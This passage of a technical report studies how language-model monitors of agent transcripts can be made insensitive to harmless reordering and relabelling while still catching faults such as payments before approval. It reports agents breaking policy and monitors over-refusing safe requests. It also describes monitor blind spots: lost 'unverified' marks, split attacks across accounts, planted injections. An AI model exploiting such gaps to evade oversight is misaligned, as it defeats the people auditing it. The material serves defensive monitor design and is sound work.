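The first term is mainly +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with small adjustments for length and format. The second is +1 if the answer agrees with its counterpart in the other order and −1 if it doesn't. (With four options, it has to match the group's most common choice.) The weight λ is normally 1. The strength with which training favours an answer is its advantage,

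A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all orders of the question.

The larger group helps, for example, when a judge always picks the first answer, and so is always right in one order and always wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate groups. Within each group every attempt gets the same reward, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing. The permutation-aware version puts both orders in one group, where each right answer gets 1 − 1 = 0 and each wrong one gets −1 − 1 = −2. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and become less likely.

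The table shows how often three models chose the same answer in both orders on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 90.6% | 91.6% |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the gain. The permutation-aware version adds 1.0 to 7.4 points, and it also raises accuracy on this test by 0.4 to 1.9 points over ordinary GRPO.

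The trained Llama model is still considerably sensitive to order on harder comparisons. On another test, JudgeBench, it chose the same answer in both orders only 58.3% of the time. Swapping the two answers in that test also swapped their labels, A and B, as it did in training. When the researchers swapped only the order and let each answer keep its label, consistency fell to 45.5%. A model can apparently learn to handle both changes together and still react to one of them alone, so a monitor needs separate tests for reordering and relabelling.

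The reward is also flawed because it is higher when a monitor is wrong in both orders than when it is right in only one. Two wrong answers that agree receive 0 each, while one right and one wrong answer receive 0 and −2. If nearly all the training transcripts contain no violations, a monitor that always answers "safe" gets almost the full reward, so the training set needs plenty of violations.

### Adapting the methods to partly ordered steps

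All these experiments used lists whose order doesn't matter, but only some steps in a transcript can move freely. Averaging should therefore use only the admissible orders, since averaging over every order would erase the difference between paying before approval and paying after it. For consistency training, a transcript's admissible orders can form one group. A version in which payment comes before approval belongs in a different group, with "unsafe" as its correct answer.

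Changing the attention mask requires more work. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest treating the input as a directed graph of tokens instead of a single line, but they tested only one set of parallel passages per prompt. The dependency graph of a transcript could supply the structure. Take the version of the payment transcript with 18 admissible orders:

- Information flows only along the arrows, so the payment can draw on the price list, the request and the approval, but not on the calendar.
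- Each step starts at the position after its latest-ending predecessor. The calendar, the price list and the request have no predecessors, so they all start at the same position.
- The final question, which asks for the verdict, can draw on every step.

The mask and the position numbers then depend only on the graph, so all 18 orders give the same output. If the agent paid before the user approved, the reversed arrow would change the mask and the numbers, so the model could still return a different verdict. A missing arrow would cause the same problem as in a standard-form converter.

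Set-Based Prompting did so badly on newer models without fine-tuning that a monitor with this layout would probably need it. As with reordering tests, parallel tool calls are the best place to start. In this case, the reason is that they resemble the sets of independent passages that researchers have already tested.

The table compares the methods. The accuracy figures come from tests on answer options, not transcripts, and have different baselines, so readers can't use them to rank the methods.

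| Method | Exactly invariant? | Cost per verdict | Access to the model's weights | Measured effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all admissible orders | Yes, apart from jitter | One call per order | Not needed | +0.4 and +1.1 points for two judges comparing pairs of answers |
| Average over a few random orders | No | One call per order drawn | Not needed | Better agreement with human scores for some judges |
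| Standard form | Yes, apart from jitter | One call, plus conversion | Not needed | +0.7 and +0.8 points with sorted options |
| Set-Based Prompting | Yes, apart from rounding | Slightly less than one ordinary call | Needed | Little change on some older models, very low accuracy on newer ones |
| PINE | Yes according to its proof | About 2 to 8 times an ordinary call | Needed | −1.1 to +5.1 points across nine models |
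| Prism-1 | Yes for the answer options, apart from rounding | About one ordinary call | Needed, with fine-tuning | −0.9 and +0.1 points |
| Shuffled training | No | One ordinary call | Needed, with fine-tuning | −0.3 points compared with the same training unshuffled |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | No | One ordinary call | Needed, with reinforcement learning | +0.4 to +1.9 points over ordinary GRPO on MT-Bench |

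A company that uses another firm's model through an online service usually can't change the attention mask, so it has to rely on averaging and standard forms. If a transcript has only a handful of admissible orders, the company can average over all of them. For longer transcripts, it can convert to the standard form and average over a fixed selection of orders built from that form. The verdict is then exactly invariant apart from jitter, and the company can set the number of model calls in advance. It can also try a second selection on a sample of transcripts to see how much the verdicts depend on which orders were selected.

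## Checking that violations of sequence are still caught

Standard forms, averaging and consistency training all make a monitor less sensitive to order. Taken too far, any of them leaves it unable to catch a payment made before approval. Let τ₀ be the transcript "approve, then pay", let τ be "pay, then approve", and let g be the swap that turns one into the other. The proof takes two lines:

1. The two transcripts contain the same steps, so τ = gτ₀.
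2. If J is invariant under every reordering, then J(τ) = J(gτ₀) = J(τ₀).

Only τ₀ complies with the policy, so a monitor that gives τ and τ₀ the same verdict is wrong about one of them. Adding randomness doesn't help. If the monitor flags τ₀ with probability p, it also flags τ with probability p. It is then correct on the violation with probability p and on the compliant run with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy on the two is one half whatever p is. A more capable model with the same invariance would do no better.

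### Faults that never reach the monitor

The same argument applies whenever the difference between a faulty run and a correct one disappears before the monitor reads it. The view, written V(τ), is the part or rendering of the transcript that the monitor actually receives. For a faulty transcript τ made from a correct run τ₀, paired discrimination is

Δ = Pr(flag | V(τ)) − Pr(flag | V(τ₀)).

If V(τ) = V(τ₀), the two probabilities are equal and the expected Δ is zero. For a monitor that ignores order, the view is in effect an unordered collection of steps, which is the same for both payment transcripts.

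Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, calls such faults "view-blind" and estimates Δ by counting pairs:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n.

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the monitor flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct run. Jitter can make a monitor flag just one of two identical inputs, but on average it does so equally often in each direction, so its effects cancel out.

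The result assumes that the verdict depends only on the view, so a monitor that can check the firm's bank account itself may still find the fault. When the views differ, detection is possible but not guaranteed.

Identifying the step where a fault began can require more complete logs than detecting that something went wrong. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested models on three reduced log formats. The models detected almost every failure, with F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms) of 99.5% to 100%, but they identified the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. With complete logs, they identified it 33.8% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model.

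### Which faults depend on order or timing

The table gives a compliant and a violating version of five short runs. In the third, the user's message is "no more deletions".

| Fault | Compliant run | Violation | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check made after the act | Check eligibility, refund | Refund, check eligibility | Order |
| Skipped precondition | Check eligibility, refund | Refund | A missing step |
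| Persistence after refusal | Delete a draft, user refuses | User refuses, delete a draft | Order |
| Confidential data read before an outside message | Email a supplier, read the salary file | Read the salary file, email a supplier | Order |
| Expired approval | Export data 12 hours after consent | Export data 48 hours after consent | Elapsed time |

A monitor that ignores order can still catch a skipped precondition check, because the check is missing from the transcript. But it loses that evidence if the agent makes the check after the step that required it.

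#### Two of them as temporal rules

Temporal logic provides a compact way to write rules about order. G means "at every step", O means "at this step or an earlier one", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The payment rule is

G(pay(x) → O approve(x)),

where x identifies a particular payment by its recipient and amount. In "pay, then approve", the rule fails at the first step because no approval comes before it. The rule about confidential data is

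G(send_outside → ¬O read_confidential).

This second rule is strict because it applies whatever the email contains. If an agent reads the salary file in the morning and orders lunch by email in the afternoon, the rule flags the email. A violation is therefore better treated as a reason for human review than as proof of a leak.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies rules like the first one to recorded agent runs. The paper's simplest version of the rule checks only whether any approval came earlier in the run, so an approval for €80 would also cover a payment of €800. Including x in the rule prevents this.

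They also wrote logs that differed only in elapsed time. Consent was valid for 24 hours, so an export after 12 hours was allowed and one after 48 hours was a violation. A standard form that drops timestamps makes those two runs identical.

The payment rule depends only on earlier steps, so a program can check it before the money leaves and block the payment if necessary. *AgentLTL* gives an example that depends on later steps, G(search → F cite), where F means "at this step or a later one". Every search must eventually lead to a citation, so a program can report a violation only after the run ends. Ordering mistakes were also common in that study's tests, which used chains of simple arithmetic tools. All seven models did worse on the overall order of tool calls than on any other part of the procedure.

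Rules containing "next" need an agreed way of counting steps. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) counts only the agent's own actions. It treats tool results as part of the calls that produced them and does not count inputs to the model. A user's approval would therefore not be a step, so "the step after approval" could mean something different there than in a log that numbers every message.

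### Evidence from a refund desk

Mohammadi's test environment is a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A script produces the correct runs by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, issuing the refund or passing the case to a person, and replying. The refund tool works even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real payment system would, so skipping the check produces no error. A program plants each fault by editing one step and rerunning the calls, so the tool results are genuine.

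The 400 transcripts include 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 runs for each of six fault types. In 175 of the faulty runs, the customer still gets the right refund or referral.

| Monitor | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 14B model, given only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0% | 0.83 |
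| Majority vote of three such checks | 84.3% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 8B model, told to check every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

Δ differs from the gap between the first two columns because it uses only the 251 faults whose original runs were among the 100 correct runs judged. The 8B model caught the most faults, but it flagged nearly everything and so did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

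The flag rate can also change while discrimination stays at zero. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version of the software that runs the model. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the model flagged 20% to 26% of the runs, down from 34% to 76%, and Δ was still zero. A team that tracked only the share of faults caught would have thought the monitor had become much worse, although it had never detected these faults.

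The model needed to see the steps to catch those faults, but seeing them was not enough. When Mohammadi showed the 14B model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, Δ for the four types was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the prompt told it to check each step. It still caught all 50 refunds issued without an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.

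The experiment's main weakness as a test of order is that all six fault types add, remove or alter something, and none simply swaps two steps. A monitor that ignored order could in principle have scored 1.00 on all six. The experiment shows that a monitor needs to receive the steps, but not whether it uses their order.

### Evidence from hospital records

Ghafouri applied the same paired design to agents that look up laboratory results and place medical orders in a simulated records system. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts, and made 416 faulty copies. There were eight types of fault, including wrong patients, tenfold dose errors and skipped laboratory checks. Six open-weight judges assessed every run.

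The table shows the judges' average results when the prompt told them to check each step. Each row adds to the information in the row above.

| What the judges received | Δ when the fault left the answer unchanged | Δ when the fault changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Results from the records | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
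| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When asked for an overall assessment instead, the judges that received only answers flagged 56% of correct runs, and their Δ on unchanged answers was again −0.01. The proof predicts a Δ of about zero for unchanged answers. Δ was also about zero for changed answers, which the proof doesn't predict because the judges' input did differ. The judges couldn't use the difference, probably because they had no records to compare the answer with.

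Adding the agent's reasoning to the monitor's input didn't improve the overall result, and it lowered Δ by 0.18 for faults in which the agent misreported a clinical value.

The fault closest to a violation of sequence is the skipped laboratory check, in which the agent places an order without first retrieving the result it depends on. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 of these runs. A rule-based checker caught all 38, and the judges caught 95% on average. Ghafouri reports that Δ, the catch rate minus the rate at which the judges flagged the corresponding correct runs, is at most 0.74 for faults involving missing steps. The 95% therefore overstates how well the judges recognised the fault, because they must also have flagged at least 21% of the correct runs from which these 38 came, compared with a false-alarm rate of 6% overall.

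The rule-based checker and the judges missed different faults. The checker caught 71% of all faults and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. For example, the checker missed all 60 wrong medical codes, and the majority vote caught all of them. The study can't show how often the checker would raise false alarms, because a run had to pass the checker to count as correct.

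The checker also found skipped checks that no one had planted. It flagged nine of the 587 ordinary agent runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that justified the decision.

Ghafouri also included 60 harmless edits, which reordered the fields within a tool call or added a trailing zero to a reported number. The paper says these edits made little difference to discrimination, but it gives no figure or flip rate, so they are only weak evidence of invariance to layout. They provide no evidence about reordering steps, because they left the steps in their original order.

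### Evidence from airline and retail service

A monitor can be very consistent and still miss the violations that matter most. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined 2,160 runs in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

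The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each transcript twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's native scoring, which compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key, on only 56.2% of runs. Nearly all the disagreement came from the judge passing runs that native scoring failed, which it did for 92.3% of those runs.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have. The main judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Some transcripts had exceeded the judge's input limit, so Im repeated the test with complete transcripts. The table shows those results, along with the results for runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect.

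| Monitor | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged every forbidden change but also most of the correct runs. Without the policy, it flagged 45% of the forbidden changes and 20% of the correct runs. The policy made it stricter but not much better at telling the two groups apart, as the gap between the two rates rose only from 25 to 27 percentage points. The groups are small and contain different tasks, so this gap is not a paired Δ.

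The simple rule compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. Its perfect score on the forbidden changes is less surprising than it sounds, because the rule uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and Im counted a change as forbidden only if the same key did not include one. A company using the rule would need to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

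The rule also ignores order, so if a task calls for a payment, the rule passes the run whether the agent paid before or after approval. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent made a required change but got its content or timing wrong.

### Restricting invariance and checking the original log

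The remedy has two parts. The first is to require invariance only under admissible reorderings. Swapping the approval and the payment is not admissible, so the proof no longer implies that the monitor must give both orders the same verdict.

A second safeguard is to run explicit sequence rules on the original log alongside the language-model monitor, and raise an alarm if either finds a problem. The rules don't make the system sensitive to harmless reordering, because a properly written rule gives the same result for every admissible order. They also provide some protection if the dependency graph is missing an arrow and the standard form puts a late approval before the payment.

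The rules must run on the original log because a shortened version can omit the evidence. Im also tested a language-model check that ran before each database change and received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status began at character 950, so the check could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times.

#### A test made of swaps

None of these three studies planted a fault that consisted only of two steps in the wrong order, so the auditor has to build that test:

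1. Collect runs in which approval comes before payment.
2. Copy each run and swap those two steps.
3. Rewrite any reasoning that the swap makes false, and use the same wording in both versions.
4. Have the monitor judge both versions with the sequence rules switched off.
5. Count b₁₀ and b₀₁.

If the monitor flags only the violation in 70 of 100 pairs and only the compliant run in 4, then Δ = (70 − 4) / 100 = 0.66. The auditor must turn off the rules for this test, because they would catch every swap and give even an order-blind monitor a high score. The auditor can turn them back on afterwards to measure the whole system. The auditor should also repeat the test after any change meant to improve invariance, because such a change can lower both the flip rate and Δ by making the monitor ignore order.

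#### Where sequence rules fail

A rule should be no stricter about sequence than the policy is. Mohammadi wrote a stricter one that required the exact sequence of the scripted refund run. It caught all 50 cases in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and it raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a language model ran the support desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other eight rules. In most of those 27 runs, the agent had referred the case to a person more than once. Such a rule would also flag admissible reorderings, which would bring back the problem that the standard form was meant to solve.

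A precise rule can flag actions indiscriminately when the logs lack a record it depends on. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on AgentDojo, a collection of runs in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so a rule requiring approval before payment flagged every payment. The logs also had no timestamps, so the researchers couldn't test time limits.

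The user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start, so better logging wouldn't have supplied the missing approvals. Approvals are much more common where the policy requires the agent to ask for them. In 52.5% of 1,980 customer-service runs from another benchmark, τ-bench, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

But those users gave permission in ordinary sentences, and a temporal rule needs a clear "approve" event. A program has to decide which sentences count as approval, and its mistakes carry over to the rule. Kekatos and colleagues had a similar problem with tool names. One of their approval keywords, "ack", also matched unrelated Slack tools until they corrected it.

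## Keeping the names and sources that an audit needs

A monitor that ignores all order can't catch a late approval. Similarly, a monitor whose verdict stays the same under every relabelling can base that verdict only on which names are the same and which are different, not on what they refer to.

Suppose a transcript says who requested a payment, who approved it and who received the money. Once arbitrary placeholders replace the names, the monitor can distinguish only five cases. One person fills all three roles, three different people fill them, or one person fills exactly two, which can happen in three ways. The monitor can still catch someone approving their own request, but it can't tell whether the approver is the finance director or an intern.

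Now suppose an agent emails a salary file. In transcript τ₁ it goes to a colleague, ben@firm.example, and in τ₂ to an outsider, kim@rival.example. Neither address appears anywhere else. If g exchanges the two addresses, then τ₂ = gτ₁, and a monitor that is invariant under every relabelling must return

J(τ₂) = J(gτ₁) = J(τ₁).

A converter that uses arbitrary placeholders writes "send FILE_1 to ADDRESS_1" both times, so even a perfect monitor can't recover the difference.

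Other steps can sometimes restore it. If the agent had earlier opened a staff directory containing Ben's address, the recipient would match an entry in τ₁ but not in τ₂. But the monitor would still need to know that the list was a staff directory, and that information is carried by a label.

### Labels that carry evidence

| Label | Two cases that arbitrary placeholders can make identical | What the monitor still needs |
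|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Archiving a mailbox, deleting it | The tool's effect |
| Address | Emailing a colleague, emailing an outsider | Whether the address is internal |
| Role of a message | The user writes "send the file", a web page contains the same words | The source of the text |
| Agent name | An agent with authority approves a change, an agent without it does | The agent's role and permissions |
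| Account name | One account makes ten requests in ten transcripts, ten accounts make one each | The same placeholder in every transcript |

**Tool names** can mislead as well as inform. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) shows that a visible name doesn't establish who provides a tool. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that, under the specification, software should not rely on these marks for security decisions. The company that runs the agent should therefore determine for itself what effect each tool has.

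An address does not always show who receives a message. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) describes an agent that sends a slide deck to a group that appears internal. The group includes an outside address, but only the mail system's records show it.

In two simulated environments, their judge that read only transcripts caught 53% of confirmed harms. Adding the alarms of a second judge, which inspected the files and settings the agent left behind, raised this to 94%. But in a separate computer-use test, the second judge raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the first. An easier precaution for email is to look up the group's members when the agent sends the message and record whether any are external.

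**Message roles** separate a user's instruction from text the agent happened to read. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models infer a text's role from its style, and the tags around it are not a reliable boundary. A program should therefore enforce any rule that depends on the tags.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two questions for which **agent names** matter: which agent caused an outcome, and who authorised it. A monitor can answer the first with a placeholder such as "AGENT_2" if the software translates it back to the original name. Answering the second requires a record of who had authority over what.

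Finding the responsible agent is difficult even with the original names. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), judges identified the agent more accurately when they read the whole log at once. Jarmak reports that the study's best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

**Account names** connect one transcript to another. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes how an attacker can split a harmful task among several accounts so that each transcript looks innocent. If the numbering restarts in every transcript, USER_1 on Monday and USER_1 on Tuesday may be different people, and an auditor can't use the labels to link one person's requests across transcripts.

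### When a claim loses its "unverified" mark

A provenance label identifies where a piece of text came from and can also record whether anyone has checked it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured the effect of removing the record of whether text was checked. The study changes a short note attached to a proposed action, not a full transcript.

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be legitimate with verified authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Eleven monitors judged every action with each of four notes. One note made no claim about authorization, one contained a planning agent's claim of authorization marked "UNVERIFIED", one contained a bare statement that the action was authorized, and one marked the authorization "VERIFIED". The table shows how often six of the monitors approved.

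| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No mark | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mark affected the verdicts of the first four monitors but not the last two. Without it, the first four treated an unverified claim of authorization almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when nobody claimed authorization and 99.4% when somebody claimed it without proof.

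Removing the mark also removed the words that attributed the claim to the planning agent, so the comparison does not isolate the mark's effect. In a further test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the actions when the label was "UNVERIFIED" and 87% when it was "requester-reported", which suggests that verification status matters more than attribution. A provenance label should therefore record both the source and whether anyone checked the claim.

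#### How ordinary handoffs remove it

Many systems shorten one agent's message before passing it to the next. Hu had two strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, check whether the shortened text still made clear that nobody had verified the message's claim. Of 60 summaries, 10% to 13% left this out entirely, depending on which model checked them. Including summaries that only weakened it raised the share to 17%. Most of the complete omissions came from the smallest summariser.

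Notes written for an agent's memory lost the status much more often. Five models wrote 50 notes each, and the share that lost it ranged from 36% to 90%. Two models labelled the notes and agreed on 93% of them, but no person labelled any.

The next experiment combined the steps. One model summarised the message, another compressed it into a memory note, and a monitor then judged the action. Hu added 16 safe requests to see whether the monitors also refused legitimate work.

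| Monitor | Risky actions approved, mark intact → after both steps | Safe requests refused, mark intact → after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% → 81% | 57% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% → 67% | 47% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% → 57% | 100% → 0% |

The low approval rates with the mark intact arose partly because monitors refused safe requests as well as risky ones. Qwen2.5-14B refused every request with the mark, so it distinguished risky requests from safe ones better without it. For the other two monitors, the gap between refusal rates for risky and safe requests narrowed without the mark, from 38 to 19 points for Llama and from 49 to 33 for Qwen2.5-7B.

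A more faithful summariser helped only a little. It raised the share of notes that kept the verification wording from 59% to 98%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The notes often stated the authorization as fact and left the caveat for the end, so a search for the word "unverified" would have passed many of them.

#### Why instructions didn't fix it

Hu then instructed six of the monitors to refuse any action whose authorization nobody had verified. This removed the effect of the missing mark for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B but increased it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With this instruction, Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of safe requests even when the note marked their authorization as verified.

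Putting the status in a structured field within the message didn't work reliably either, because the language model summarizing the message could rewrite the field. After one summary, Qwen2.5-7B had preserved a JSON status field in 85% to 88% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 10%. When the status was written in ordinary prose, Qwen preserved it in 20% to 25% of cases and Llama in 100%.

Hu therefore proposes storing the authorization status outside the text, attached to the specific claim, and having the monitor read it directly. Hu did not build or test this. The main evidence comes from eleven small models, none of them frontier monitors, so the approval rates may not carry over to stronger ones. The losses in summaries and memory notes are still a reason to use structured records with any monitor.

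### Testing whether the agent treats people alike

Monitor invariance concerns only finished transcripts. An auditor may also want to know whether the *agent* would have acted differently for a customer with another name, which requires running the agent again. If A(x) is the transcript that the agent produces for request x, and g exchanges two customers' names, an even-handed agent should satisfy, apart from jitter,

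A(gx) = gA(x).

Suppose a refund agent asks customers with foreign-sounding names for a receipt but pays everyone else at once. The policy may permit both, so a monitor can rightly pass every transcript. An auditor can find the difference only by grouping the runs by name, which is impossible if every record replaces the name with CUSTOMER_1.

Fairness researchers face a similar choice. "Fairness through unawareness" means hiding a sensitive attribute from whoever makes the decision. California's rules for race-blind charging do this by requiring that race, physical descriptions and people's names be redacted from crime reports, as *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) explains. Other details, such as a neighbourhood, can still hint at the attribute. "Counterfactual fairness" means that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group, so testing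 for it requires knowing which group each case represents.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) use name swaps to test decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. They give otherwise identical profiles six names that suggest different combinations of race and gender. They acknowledge that this test is weaker than the causal definition of counterfactual fairness, because names also differ in familiarity and in the social class they suggest.

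Across 7,909 decisions by four models, names had a small but consistent effect in four of the hiring tests. The effect was 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls, and names associated with white men scored lowest. Each decision was a single model call with no tools, so the results provide little evidence about long agent runs.

The statistical warning from Morla and colleagues is more widely useful. Even with no bias, the gap between the highest and lowest of six noisy scores is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. In an earlier draft, they had read a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. An auditor who compares six groups therefore needs a jitter baseline that also uses six runs.

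Using different kinds of swap helps to separate a reaction to a name from a reaction to a group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of triage decisions, sometimes replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" to keep the suggested race and gender the same, and sometimes changes only the stated gender.

General tests of agent invariance don't resolve this question. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) reworded 19 science problems in several ways, including by reordering independent facts, but never swapped names. The share of responses whose similarity to a reference solution barely changed, which the paper counts as stable, ranged from 27.0% to 79.6% across models. The researchers ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the instability is probably random variation between runs. The paper also concludes that larger models are less robust, but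 in two of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the higher share of stable responses.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports one of the few tests of monitors that change the transcript itself. Eighteen models judged 3,000 real contact-centre conversations, answering questions such as whether the human agent had greeted the customer. The researchers varied 13 features, including the agent's name, politeness and past performance scores. Verdicts flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of cases, depending on the model. These raw rates combine all 13 features, so they don't show how much names alone contributed.

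A monitor doesn't need the agent's name to answer such a question, and hiding the name would stop it from affecting the verdict. The company should still keep the original names, because it needs them to check how it treats people.

### Typed placeholders

A typed placeholder hides a name but keeps the property that the policy depends on. Ben's address becomes INTERNAL_ADDRESS_1 and Kim's becomes EXTERNAL_ADDRESS_1. If t(n) is the type of name n, the monitor has to be invariant only under relabellings that satisfy

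t(g(n)) = t(n) for every name n.

Exchanging two colleagues is still harmless, but exchanging a colleague with an outsider is no longer on the "unchanged" list.

The monitor still can't distinguish between names of the same type. For example, the firm's lawyer and its main competitor are both external. The designer could give them different types, but if every name had its own type, the monitor would no longer ignore any relabelling. A sensible compromise is to use different types only where the policy makes a distinction, and to add types when a new rule needs them.

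A wrong type may be worse than none, because it gives the monitor false information in a form that looks official. The software should take types from the staff directory and the permission system, and never guess them from the names. Masking every mention of a name can also be hard. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) gave tools opaque names and also had to mask 3,220 mentions in the documentation, and some brand names could remain.

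Even accurate placeholders may remove useful context. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced 15 tool names with `tool_00` to `tool_14` but kept the descriptions. Tool-call accuracy fell from 100% to 80% for one small model and from 73% to 47% for another, while a third stayed at 100%. These models were choosing tools, not monitoring. The placeholders also had no types, and typed ones might reduce accuracy less.

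### Provenance labels as separate fields

For the payment transcript, the approval record could contain these fields:

- **Source:** the user, through an authenticated session.
- **Status:** verified by the approval system.
- **Scope:** €80 to the rental firm.
- **Valid until:** 18:00 that day.

The agent's software writes the fields when the approval arrives, and no language model can edit them. A program can then compare the fields with the payment, and the monitor can read them alongside the text.

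*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) offers some support for keeping provenance apart from names. Its method embeds a signal in the text that shows which agent wrote each part. Replacing personal details with placeholders such as [NAME] and [EMAIL] barely affected how well that signal could be recovered.

The labels are less reliable once text passes through a model. If an agent reads a user's message and a web page and then writes an email, nobody can yet trace each phrase to its source, which *Kairos* (2026) calls an open problem. Software can label the whole email as influenced by the web page, but then much of what the agent writes soon carries that label. *AGATE* (2026) reports that content-based checks have related problems when an agent rewrites a value or legitimately reuses earlier text.

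Labels can also go out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes approvals that somebody revokes before the agent acts, or that don't cover what the agent does. The program should check the approval at the moment of payment and record the result. Even a current label shows only where a statement came from and who checked it, and a verified user can still be mistaken or lying.

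### A sealed key to the original names

The company can store the converter's table of original names separately from the transcripts and restrict who may open it. A reviewer could use the table to investigate an alarm, and a fairness auditor could use it to group runs by customer. The company would also need it to assign new types to old transcripts after a policy change. If an account had the same placeholder in every transcript, monitors could link that account's requests without opening the table.

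That link also makes people easier to identify, and masking names is weak protection. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), at least one AI agent with web search could still identify the person in 85.3% of transcripts after software had masked the names. The transcripts therefore need access controls too, even without the key.

The live monitor can't open the key, so it will miss violations that depend on a particular name, such as a payment to a supplier on a sanctions list. A simple program can check the original log for listed names before the conversion, as the sequence rules do for order. Violations that involve unlisted names can't be caught until a reviewer with access to the key looks at the run.

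## Setting the acceptance test and reporting the result

An auditor now has two measurements to judge a monitor by: its excess flip rate under harmless changes, and its paired discrimination, Δ, on planted faults. The acceptance test sets a limit on each:

- **A ceiling on excess flips.** For every harmless change in the inventory, the upper end of the 95% interval must be at or below the ceiling.
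- **A floor on discrimination.** For every class of fault, the lower end of the 95% interval must be at or above the floor.

Using the ends of the interval stops a monitor from passing a small test by luck. If an interval straddles a limit, the result is "undecided" and the auditor needs more cases. The auditor should set both limits before seeing any results.

### Three invented monitors

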